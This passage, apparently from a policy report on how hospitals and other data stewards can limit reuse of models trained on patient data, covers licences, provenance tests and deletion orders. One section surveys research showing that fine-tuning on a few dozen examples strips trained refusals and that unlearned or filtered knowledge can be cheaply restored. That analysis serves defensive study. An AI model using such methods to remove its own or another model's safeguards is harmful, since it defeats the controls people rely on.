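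Confidentiality is a stronger basis for claims against later users. In many countries, the owner of confidential information can sue someone who obtains it knowing that whoever disclosed it had no right to do so. This would help the hospital if an employee leaked the speech model to a recruiter, but not if the hospital had let the developer publish the weights.

Even if weights can be owned, they probably belong to whoever trained the model, not to the steward that supplied the data. A steward that wants to rely on a licence should therefore have the developer either transfer its rights in the weights or agree to release the weights only on terms the steward has approved.

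A steward might instead own copyright in the data, such as doctors' notes, and argue that the model contains a copy. Two courts ruled differently on this kind of argument in November 2025. The High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model which stored no pictures was not an infringing copy. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they could reproduce. A chatbot that recites discharge letters would be at risk under the Munich approach, but a model that outputs only a probability would likely be safe under either.

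### One model in three hands

Suppose an approved researcher trains the speech model, and the hospital lets her take the weights for clinical use only. She passes them to a company, which fine-tunes the model on telephone calls and uploads the result to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, where a recruiter downloads it.

| Who has the model | Claim under a contract | Claim under copyright, if it covers weights and the hospital owns it | Other steps |
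|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Yes, for breaking the agreement she signed | Yes, but the contract is easier to prove | Ban her and her institution |
| Company | Only if it signed with the hospital or agreed that the hospital could enforce its contract with the researcher | Yes, for copying and altering the model without permission | Demand that it delete the model and withdraw the upload |
| Recruiter | Only if it accepted the terms when downloading | Yes, and this may be the hospital's only claim | Ask Hugging Face to remove the model, or complain to a regulator |

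Good drafting helps the hospital most against the company. English law allows a contract to give an outsider the right to enforce it, so the hospital could require the researcher to give it that right in any deal she makes. If the company knew about the restriction and persuaded her to break it, the hospital could also sue the company for inducing a breach of contract. But if the researcher hid the restriction from the company, the hospital may have a contract claim only against her, and she is unlikely to be able to pay much.

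The recruiter may also be acting in good faith, for example if the company labelled its upload "Apache 2.0", a standard permissive licence that allows almost any use. That label gives the recruiter no rights if the hospital owns copyright in the weights, because the company cannot grant permission it never had. If there is no copyright, the recruiter didn't need permission. The uncertainty about copyright therefore has the greatest effect on the recruiter, who is furthest from the hospital.

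### Licences whose restrictions must be passed on

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people use, alter and share a model, but they forbid certain uses and require anyone who shares the model to impose the same restrictions on the next user. The version attached to the image generator Stable Diffusion forbids uses that harm people because of their predicted personal characteristics, which would seem to cover rejecting applicants who sound depressed. This licence also forbids using the model to give medical advice, so a hospital couldn't adopt the text unchanged.

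*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) found RAIL licences on 12.1% of Hugging Face models and standard open-source licences on 61.5%. Two RAIL licences may forbid different things, because an online generator offers 25 restrictions to choose from and other organisations have added, dropped and reworded clauses.

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) require anyone who shares one of these medical models, or a modified version, to put the use restrictions into an enforceable agreement with the recipient and supply a copy of the terms. The terms also cover any new model trained on the outputs of Google's models to perform similarly. If Google ends the agreement because of a breach, the user must delete the model and everything derived from it. Google also reserves the right to restrict use remotely, which is realistic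 for a model on its own servers but not for weights on a user's own computer.

Some medical models carry even broader terms. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) reports that the download terms of CONCH, a model for pathology images, prohibit commercial use of any model trained on its outputs.

A developer can strengthen a licence with a gate, a page where each person must accept the terms before downloading. The gate records each person's agreement, but it covers only people who use that page. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the download page for Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy, but that the weights are under Apache 2.0. That licence lets a user share the weights without the policy, so the next person may never have agreed to it.

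### Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech technology for the Māori language. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the data without claiming to own it in the usual sense. *HE REO TUKU IHO, HE REO ORA*, Te Hiku's journal article about its work, connects guardianship with data sovereignty, a people's authority over its own data.

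The licence binds Te Hiku as well as outsiders. People who record their voices in its Rongo app allow Te Hiku Media to use the recordings to improve its pronunciation and speech recognition models. In return, Te Hiku promises to use the data only in ways that fit the licence's values and *tikanga* (Māori customary practice) and help to revitalise the language. The licence also forbids anyone to use Kaituhi, Te Hiku's transcription tool, to build Māori datasets or language models. Without this ban, a competitor could have Kaituhi transcribe thousands of hours of speech and train a model on the transcripts.

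Te Hiku decides requests for access partly by who is asking. According to *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, it gives priority to Indigenous communities and to people committed to helping them revive their languages. A RAIL licence can't do this, because it offers the same terms to everyone.

Te Hiku calls the text a "living license" that it will change as it sees fit. This suits a continuing relationship, but a court might hesitate to hold a stranger to terms that can change or depend on values they don't know. New Zealand is probably the best place to bring such a case, because its Supreme Court recognised in 2022 that tikanga can inform the country's common law. A court in California has no similar precedent. The licence also doesn't bind developers who get Māori speech elsewhere. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper on internet audio that included some Māori,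 which Te Hiku has criticised as a form of colonisation.

### The MIMIC hospital records

MIMIC is a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital and one of the most widely used datasets in medical AI. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shares it through PhysioNet, an online repository. Before getting access, each researcher must have her identity and purpose checked, complete a training course and sign the data use agreement herself. PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* explains that she can't share the data even with her own team or students.

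The agreement limits the data to lawful scientific research and forbids the researcher to give anyone else access. Her duties continue after the agreement ends. The agreement does not mention models, but PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tells researchers to treat any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the data. This resembles NIH's rule on data derivatives but is worded more weakly, as a guideline that researchers "should" follow. A researcher who published the weights of such a model could argue that she had promised only to protect the data.

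Many researchers do keep their models inside PhysioNet. Because such models might leak patients' information, Lehman and Johnson (2023) released the four language models in *Clinical-T5* on PhysioNet, more than a year before the guidelines came out. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) also restricts its model adapter to PhysioNet. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. But *ClinicalBERT*, which learned from about 880 million words of MIMIC notes, is public, and so is Google's MedGemma, which learned partly from MIMIC's chest X-rays and reports.

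| Model | Where people can get it | Who can get it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical-T5 | PhysioNet | Approved users who sign the data agreement | Research only |
| MIMIC-SR-ICD11 adapter | PhysioNet | Approved users who sign the data agreement | Research only, with no copies on public sites |
| ClinicalBERT | Hugging Face | Anyone | MIT licence, which allows commercial use |
| MedGemma | Hugging Face and Google | Anyone who accepts Google's terms | Google's restrictions, which users must pass on |

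The MIT licence is a standard permissive software licence, and its name doesn't mean that the MIT laboratory approved the release. Hugging Face's *ClinicalBERT* page lists MIMIC as the source but includes none of PhysioNet's conditions, so an insurer could build a product on the model without seeing "research only". It isn't clear that anyone broke a rule, since the paper describing the model was published in 2019, five years before the guidelines. The privacy risk is probably also lower than for a chatbot, because ClinicalBERT fills in missing words, and Lehman and Johnson consider leaks more likely from models that generate text.

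MedGemma came out a year after the guidelines. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* credits the MIT laboratory and the hospital for the X-rays but mentions no special permission to release the model outside PhysioNet, though Google may have obtained one privately. PhysioNet checks each applicant, whereas access to MedGemma is automatic. Google's *MedGemma model card* on Hugging Face says requests are "processed immediately". A user has also uploaded a copy of a later version to Hugging Face. Its page, *medgemma-1.5-4b-it*, names Google's terms but shows no step where a downloader has to accept them.

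PhysioNet also depends on researchers to follow its rules when they train a model. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) report that their company fine-tuned an open-weight model on MIMIC notes from 702 hospital admissions. They used Google's Gemini to write its practice questions, and state that every provider complied with the data rules. In *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), PhysioNet requires that outside services keep none of the data, but acknowledges that it can't verify what they do.

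Access to a model can be restricted even when it is hosted on a public site. Stanford researchers put a model trained on health records on Hugging Face, where users need a data licence and proof that they have taken the same training course PhysioNet uses. This keeps most of PhysioNet's protection and lets developers use familiar software, but it can't stop an approved user from uploading a second copy.

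### How often licence terms disappear

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared licence labels across 320,065 links between a model on Hugging Face and one derived from it. The label changed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000 cases, usually to something more permissive, and stayed the same in the other 85%. Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, has terms that users must pass on, but when the label changed on a model derived from Gemma, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. Not every change is a breach, since many licences allow new terms.

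Licence labels can also be lost when developers build on existing models. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) analysed 908,449 related models and found at least one licence risk or conflicting label in 55.46% of them. Half the models derived directly from Gemma had no licence information. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found 188,976 models without licence information and 128,157 with it in another sample.

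Licence terms are lost more often when someone trains a model on a dataset or builds a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that only 20.7% of models trained on non-commercial datasets had a non-commercial licence. They also checked 362,424 links from models to GitHub projects and judged that 35.5% broke the model's licence. Where the model had a licence written for AI, often with use restrictions, 0.4% of projects kept that type of licence.

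The 35.5% figure probably overstates the problem. It falls to 3.2% under the European Union's table of compatible licences, which has no rules for AI use restrictions, so nearly all of the difference depends on how one interprets those restrictions. Many projects also contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face, where its terms are still shown. These projects haven't passed on the weights, and their own licences may cover only their code.

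A correct licence label isn't enough either. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues looked for the licence text in 4,077 models with permissive labels, and 95.8% didn't have it. When datasets came with complete notices, only 27.59% of the models trained on them kept those notices. These are the easiest licence conditions to meet, since they require little more than copying a text file. Developers who neglect them are unlikely to take more trouble over a list of forbidden uses.

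The more serious gap for a steward is that most models don't name their training data. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 7.1% do. If a model doesn't name its data, even a diligent user could not discover that a hospital's conditions applied.

### Bans, audits and damages

A steward's most practical sanction is to refuse further access, as UK Biobank did with the hospitals linked to the Xianyu listings, but losing access does not deter a recruiter who never wanted the data. PhysioNet can likewise end its agreement with a researcher, but because the agreement is with her personally, her university has less reason to supervise her.

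Audit rights help a steward find breaches. The clause drafted earlier for the speech model includes them, but PhysioNet's agreement and Google's terms do not.

A hospital would probably recover little money if a recruiter used its model in breach of contract, because damages normally compensate the claimant for a loss and the hospital would have lost little or nothing. The person harmed is the job applicant, who has no contract with anyone. The agreement could instead set a fixed payment for each breach, which English courts will enforce unless it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. An injunction, a court order to stop using the model, would usually be more useful to the hospital than money.

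Regulators can impose larger penalties, but these may not reach later users either, as with the fines under the European Health Data Space.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further by making companies destroy models built on wrongly obtained data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models or algorithms developed with users' photos. By then it had renamed itself Paravision and said that its newest model didn't use Everalbum users' photos, so it probably lost only older technology.

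In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. A 2023 settlement required the doorbell company Ring to delete models derived from customers' videos it had unlawfully reviewed. Later that year, the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face recognition images and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

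The Rite Aid order is the most useful precedent for stewards because it is meant to cover models held by third parties. But it does this by requiring Rite Aid to send them instructions, and a third party that ignores those instructions hasn't broken any order addressed to it.

Verification is the weak point in all these cases. Everalbum, for example, had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Lying in one is a crime, which deters executives, but the FTC does not appear to have published an independent check that any of these models is gone. Like UK Biobank's audits, such a check couldn't rule out a hidden copy.

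A steward can't issue orders like these itself, but it can complain to the regulator or rely on a deletion duty in its own agreement.

### Showing that one model descends from another

To enforce any of these terms, the owner must show where a suspect model came from. If the owner can get the model's weights, it can compare them with those of its own model. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights, while fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly.

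Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). The units inside a model can change places without affecting its output. The test shuffles one model's units many times and compares each shuffled version with the other model. If the two models are unrelated, the unshuffled version should be no more similar to the other model than the shuffled ones are. Unrelated models would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of the unshuffled version being more similar than all of 999 shuffled versions. The test correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models. Someone could defeat it by shuffling a stolen model's units before publishing it, so the researchers designed a second test that matches units by how they respond to the same input. The second test withstood such attempts to disguise a model, but it doesn't give an exact probability.

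A company that offers the model only as an online service can hide its weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena therefore compared only the models' answers. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of those their method flagged were derived from the model being tested for, and it found 80–90% of the derived models. Results could be much worse in a search of a whole public site, where few models would be related. If 10 of 1,000 models are derived from the hospital's, and the test finds 85% of those but also flags 1% of the others, it will flag eight or nine derived models and about ten unrelated ones, which is good enough to decide whom to investigate but not whom to sue.

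A steward can prepare better evidence before training starts by shuffling the training examples and recording their order. Language models tend to remember the examples they saw late in training slightly better than those they saw early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency to check whether a suspect model is more confident about the later examples, a pattern that an unrelated model should not show. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the odds of a chance match were below about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. A TRE could keep such a record for every model trained inside it with almost no extra work.

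Hospitals have an extra problem because they often supply data only for fine-tuning. If the speech model began as a public model, a rival's product may resemble it because both companies started from that public model. The hospital would have to show that the rival's product also shares the much smaller changes made by training on the hospital's patient recordings. None of the three studies makes that the main test. The classifier in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* can predict a missing licence, but a prediction doesn't prove copying.

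Even a good test needs someone with the authority to act on its results. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared the models' weights and claimed that Huawei had based one of its Pangu models on Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it, and no court or neutral expert seems to have settled the dispute.

### Whether a seldom-enforced licence is worth having

Supporters of use-restricting licences argue that most people follow clear rules without being sued. MIMIC offers some evidence for this. Its data agreement never mentioned models, yet several teams kept their models on PhysioNet, and *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) describes a team that released no MIMIC-trained weights. These teams are academics who will want data again, so they have more reason to behave well than a recruiter does. But a large employer has lawyers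 who read licences, and they might well reject a product whose licence bans screening applicants.

Public embarrassment can enforce a norm faster than a court can. In 2024 a team that included Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V. Developers in Beijing noticed that it could read ancient Chinese characters from bamboo strips, a skill their own model had learned from unpublished data. The students apologised and withdrew the model within days. A written licence makes such complaints easier, because the owner can point to a specific promise and give the hosting site Hugging Face a reason to remove the copy.

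An argument against these licences is that they mostly restrict people who were unlikely to misuse the models. A cautious clinic may give up a useful model because its lawyer can't tell whether a vague restriction applies, while a careless recruiter may download a copy that no longer includes the licence terms. Even when the terms stay attached, private use of a small model is hard to police.

The greater danger is that a steward approves a release it would otherwise have refused, because it relies on the licence to prevent the worst uses. If a steward would be willing to publish a model without a licence, it is still worth attaching one, since doing so takes little effort and will influence some users. A hospital that could not accept a recruiter using its speech model should not publish the weights under any licence.

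## Testing whether limits survive fine-tuning, merging and distillation

A steward that doesn't trust a licence might try to build its limits into the model, so that they apply even to people who never read the terms. The steward can withhold data so that the model never learns a subject. The developer can train the model to behave in a certain way, such as refusing questions about insurance premiums. Or it can try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call machine unlearning.

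Whether further training undoes a limit depends mostly on what the weights already contain. If a model never learned a subject, someone needs data to teach it. Training a model to refuse changes its responses but leaves the knowledge in place, so a few examples of answering instead of refusing can reverse it. Unlearning mostly hides the knowledge in practice, although in theory it should have the same result as withholding the data.

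### Withheld knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of withholding in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter took out 8–9% of all documents, many of them harmless. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about the missing subject.

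The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about that subject, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with protections added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the protections added to the other models. A clinic that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own paperwork is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

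Restoring it is easier than it looks from these figures. The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of what the model originally learned from. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to restore it would cost less than $100. In their own experiment, they trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on non-viral protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing viral sequences restored nearly all the lost performance and cost at most about $80, even for the largest model.

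But those sequences were public, and Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding suitable data. Cheap computing doesn't help someone who can't get the records of a rare disease because one registry holds them all. Withholding data therefore limits what models learn for as long as the data stay scarce, and that scarcity also gives a steward its bargaining power. A leak like UK Biobank's could end the limit for every model at once.

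Fine-tuning on related data can partly restore an ability that filtering weakened. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins only, it recovered 63% of the performance it had lost in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model never caught up.

Two other tests withheld medical knowledge, so they are closer to a health steward's concerns. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Removing individual medical words and phrases worked better than removing whole documents, and the largest model's scores on two medical exams were close to what guessing would give. Restoring its ability to predict medical research text took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as restoring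 that ability in a model that had learned medicine and then unlearned it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also trained the model to get worse at medical text at regular intervals during pretraining. The table shows how much medical text a model with about a billion weights then needed to predict research articles as well as an unfiltered one.

| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it |
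|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |

With suppression, the protection was about 20 times as durable as with document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. Two million tokens is still only a shelf of books, and medical articles are easy to find. The measure also favors the attacker, because a model can pick up the wording of research articles without learning much medicine. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning well beyond this point, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone, but no worse than the one with token filtering.

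Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that *Deep Ignorance* found much real resistance. They took its published models and rewrote some of the weights without changing any of the models' answers. After 293 steps of fine-tuning on questions about the withheld subject, the rewritten filtered model got 69.3% of those questions right, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model in its original form. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once one allows for such rewriting.

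Their conclusion seems a little too strong. On questions the models had not practised, the rewritten filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%. Part of the gap may therefore be real, although three runs of each are too few to be sure. The criticism also concerns how fast a model learns once somebody has the data, so it doesn't help an insurer who has none.

Whether a limit lasts also depends on how much the steward withholds. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from the research so far that filtering out a whole field of science can give lasting protection, but filtering out a niche topic does not. This suggests that a steward may struggle to keep one narrow topic out of a model trained on the rest of medicine.

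### Supplying the missing knowledge at the time of use

A model may be able to answer questions about a subject filtered out of its training data if someone gives it the right document. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the question came with the abstract that contained the answer. A filtered model connected to a search engine might therefore still answer questions about the missing subject. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same point about unlearning, since a prompt can reintroduce what the developer removed.

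O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can find the document, a person could use it directly, so the model adds little. This argument holds better for a single fact than for a long task, where a model could read hundreds of papers in the time a person reads one. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model with little knowledge of a subject may search badly, as people do outside their own field, but they knew of no test of this in large models.

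A technical response is to add a second defence, circuit breaking, which disrupts how the model internally processes a subject. Filtered models with this defence failed to use the abstracts even when the abstracts contained the answer. However, no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

The objection is weaker when a steward's data teach a skill rather than facts. A model can learn from a textbook that depressed patients pause for longer, but the textbook does not contain the patterns in thousands of recordings. Someone could try putting sample recordings into the prompt, but a steward that has kept its recordings secure still controls the supply.

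### Trained refusals

Refusals are much easier to remove. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could undo refusals in both Llama-2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI offered only as an online service. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute later confirmed that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough. The GPT-3.5 result means keeping the weights private does not protect refusals if customers can fine-tune the model through the service.

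Newer open-weight models have done no better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of them with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions with special defences. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. At least one form of tampering raised each model above 0.74 while lowering its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. In early tests on larger models, fine-tuning on 64 examples brought one with 32 billion weights to 0.86 and one with 70 billion to 0.93.

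Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. A clinic that trains a chatbot on its own appointment letters could damage a safeguard without noticing, so it should repeat its safety tests after every round of training, even if the new data look harmless.

The defences were disappointing. One lowered a model's worst score by 0.12, but that model got only about 18% on the general knowledge test before any tampering, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Casper and colleagues found similar problems across the field. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best last several hundred when other teams test them.

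These experiments used requests that most developers already try hard to make their models refuse, such as those for help with crimes. A hospital's developer would probably put far less work into making a model refuse to discuss insurance premiums, so there is little reason to expect that refusal to last longer.

### Unlearning

A steward may want a model to unlearn certain records because patients have withdrawn, or because the steward has discovered that the developer should never have had the records. Retraining without them is the reliable solution, but it may be too expensive for a large model. Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result at a small fraction of the cost.

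*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows why the result is hard to trust. The researchers trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English one's outputs, even on Korean text, until the outputs were almost indistinguishable. No real unlearning method could be expected to match this, because a developer wouldn't have a model that never saw the data to copy from. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because it had kept knowledge of Korean that its outputs no longer showed.

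A steward that checked only the model's answers would have approved it. A better test is to retrain a copy briefly on the removed material. If the copy learns it faster than a model that had never seen it, the original probably retained some of it.

Tests in 2026 have mostly confirmed the problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), however, reports an addition to existing methods that reduced how much knowledge came back on three datasets. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning lasts longer when it changes the weights that matter most for the unwanted knowledge and spares those that matter for everything else. These methods reduce how much knowledge returns but do not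 reliably prevent its return.

Repeated removal requests can also undo some of the earlier unlearning. *CATA* (2026) describes a model that unlearned several categories one after another. Its accuracy on the earlier categories fell when it unlearned them, then partly recovered as it unlearned later ones. The experiment did not involve individual patients, but the result should concern a steward that passes on withdrawals every month, because removing July's patients might partly restore what the model had learned about June's.

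Lee and colleagues found that unlearning is more durable when a new model, starting from random weights, is trained to imitate the unlearned one. The new model copies the behaviour but picks up little of the knowledge still hidden in the old weights. In some tests it resisted relearning almost as well as a model that had never been trained on the data. A less compute-intensive variant, which starts from a damaged copy of the old weights, took 60–80% of the computing needed to retrain from scratch. For a model as quick to train as Foresight, that saving is hardly worth the extra uncertainty.

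A developer can avoid the need for unlearning by keeping some knowledge separate during training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights so that what they learned about certain subjects, such as virology, went mostly into separate modules. With a module removed, a model was about as hard to retrain on that subject as one that had never seen the data. The test covered only about half a million tokens of retraining, so it provides little evidence about how the method would hold up against a determined attacker. This approach could appeal to a steward because a developer could give clinics the full model and publish a version without the module trained on patients' records.

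### How long each limit lasts

The table assumes that whoever keeps the weights private also prevents customers from fine-tuning the model.

| Kind of limit | Weights kept private | Weights released | What a new data source can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge never learned | Lasts, unless users can supply the missing documents | Lasts until someone gets similar data, after which the computing may cost under $100 | Most of the missing ability, if the data cover the same subject |
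| Trained refusal | Works on many users, though some will find wording that gets round it | A few dozen examples can remove it, and harmless training can weaken it | The willingness to answer; the knowledge never left |
| Knowledge unlearned afterwards | Stays hidden from most users, unless a prompt supplies it again | Often returns after brief training | Most of the knowledge, sometimes even if the new data are unrelated |

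The dollar figure comes from models with at most 7 billion weights. Restoring a much larger model would cost an attacker more, but it might still be cheap compared with training one from scratch.

### Merging

Merging combines several trained models into one, usually without further training on the original data. The simplest way is to average their weights, which works best when the models began as copies of the same one. A developer could fine-tune one copy of a public model on a hospital's letters and another on legal documents, then average the two to get a model with some of the skills of each.

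Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, measured how much of each skill survives merging. They trained separate copies of a public model with 7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens each of mathematics, computer code and educational text. They compared averaging these copies with their own method, which trains a separate module on each dataset and sends each piece of text to the most suitable modules.

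| Model | Maths score | Code score |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Copy trained on maths | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Copy trained on code | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| Average of the weights | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Combined modules | 50.7 | 17.3 |

Averaging lost most of the specialised skill, but the merged model was still twice as good at maths as the public one. The modular method kept nearly all of the specialised skill. A hospital's data can therefore improve a model whose developer never saw the records or dealt with the hospital.

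A merged model can also reproduce text that one of its modules was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave their models the openings of 10,000 documents from the maths data and counted how often the models produced a near-copy of the rest. The model trained on maths did so for 1.6% of the documents, and the model with combined modules for 0.7%. The public model, which was not trained on the data, did so for 0.1%, because some passages are predictable. With 10,000 discharge letters, a rate of 0.7% would mean near-copies of 70 letters. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy, and a steward should apply its usual disclosure tests before it contributes a module.

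An advantage of modules is that they can be removed later. When Shi and colleagues removed the module trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed at anything else. Once a developer has averaged the weights, there is no comparable way to remove what one dataset contributed. But whoever has the complete model file decides whether to remove a module, and an insurer that finds it useful will leave it in.

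There is less evidence on how merging affects refusals. Casper and colleagues list merging and distillation among the changes that can make a model less safe, but note that nobody had yet studied them as deliberate attacks on models built to resist tampering.

### Distillation

A developer could distil the admissions model by training a new one on its predictions for 100,000 invented patients. Most of what the new model learns still comes from the hospital's patients, even if it never processes a real record.

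In the Korean experiment, the new model did not pick up abilities that the old one had but did not display. This helps a steward only if the unwanted ability is hidden. Every answer the admissions model gives contains the prediction that an insurer wants, so distillation copies that prediction very well. Distillation is less likely to copy a refusal, because the developer can choose questions that never trigger one.

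Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that a language model can pass traits to another model through data that seem unrelated to those traits. Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers, for example, passed on a habit of answering in German. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a follow-up on three small open-weight models, with traits such as a love of owls. The researchers discard any of the first model's text that refers to the trait, then train a second model on the rest.

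In these experiments both models start from the same weights, so the results may not apply when a rival distils a hospital's model into one of a different design. But when the starting weights are the same, a steward shouldn't assume that removing every medical term from the training text also removes the influence of the steward's data on the distilled model.

### Abilities that outlast retraining

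Most of these experiments test whether an unwanted ability comes back. But a steward's data often gives the model a wanted ability that the steward would like only certain people to use. That ability tends to survive later training. Earlier research by Jain and colleagues, quoted at the start of O'Brien and colleagues' paper, found that "fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying model capabilities."

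How well a model retains an ability may depend on when the steward's data enters training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a skill survives later fine-tuning better if the model was already trained on the relevant data during pretraining. The experiments included models with only 135 million weights, about half the size of Foresight. If the result holds for medical records, a model trained on them from the beginning should retain what it learned better than a general chatbot trained on them only at the end.

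Further training can weaken a model's existing abilities. When Shi and colleagues trained their public model on 50 billion tokens of code, its score on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge fell from 57% to 30%, not far above guessing. But they trained it on a huge amount of data about a very different subject, and they were not trying to preserve its general knowledge.

An insurer that downloaded the admissions model would have no reason to do anything similar. It would fine-tune the model on its own customers' claims, which involve the same illnesses, drugs and hospital stays as the patients' records. Each round of training would probably make the model better at predicting which customers will be expensive and weaken any refusal the hospital had asked for.

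## Keeping the model and offering access to it

An insurer needs the admissions model's weights to fine-tune it on its customers' claims. A steward can prevent this by never releasing the weights, but then it needs another way for doctors and researchers to benefit from the model. The steward can publish only what researchers learn from the model, or run the model itself and answer other people's queries. Hospitals can also divide up the training, which keeps their records separate but does less to control the finished model.

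### Letting only the findings leave

medConfidential argues for the strictest version. Researchers would build and test a model inside the TRE, and what came out would be "the new knowledge, not the large model itself". Its example of a good finding comes from RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid-19 treatments, which showed that the steroid dexamethasone helped some groups of patients more than others. Doctors could read that result, argue with it and change what they prescribed. Nobody can do that with a file of weights.

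The example makes the argument look a little stronger than it is. RECOVERY assigned treatments at random, so the researchers could attribute differences in survival to the drug. A model trained on ordinary records lacks this advantage because doctors choose who gets which drug. It may suggest a treatment worth testing, but convincing evidence would still have to come from a trial.

A bigger difficulty is that many useful models don't produce a finding anyone could write down. A hospital that wants to know which of tonight's patients will still need a bed next week needs a prediction for each one. If the prediction depends on thousands of codes in a patient's history, somebody has to run the model on that history.

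The steward can measure how much accuracy it would give up by publishing only findings. Suppose the researchers turn the admissions model into a simple score, with two points for being over 75 and three for a hospital stay in the past year, and test both on the same held-back patients. If the model is right for 86% and the score for 85% (invented figures), the steward can publish the score and keep the model. If the score is right for only 78%, hospitals would lose much of the benefit. An insurer could also use the published score, so even publishing only findings doesn't control use.

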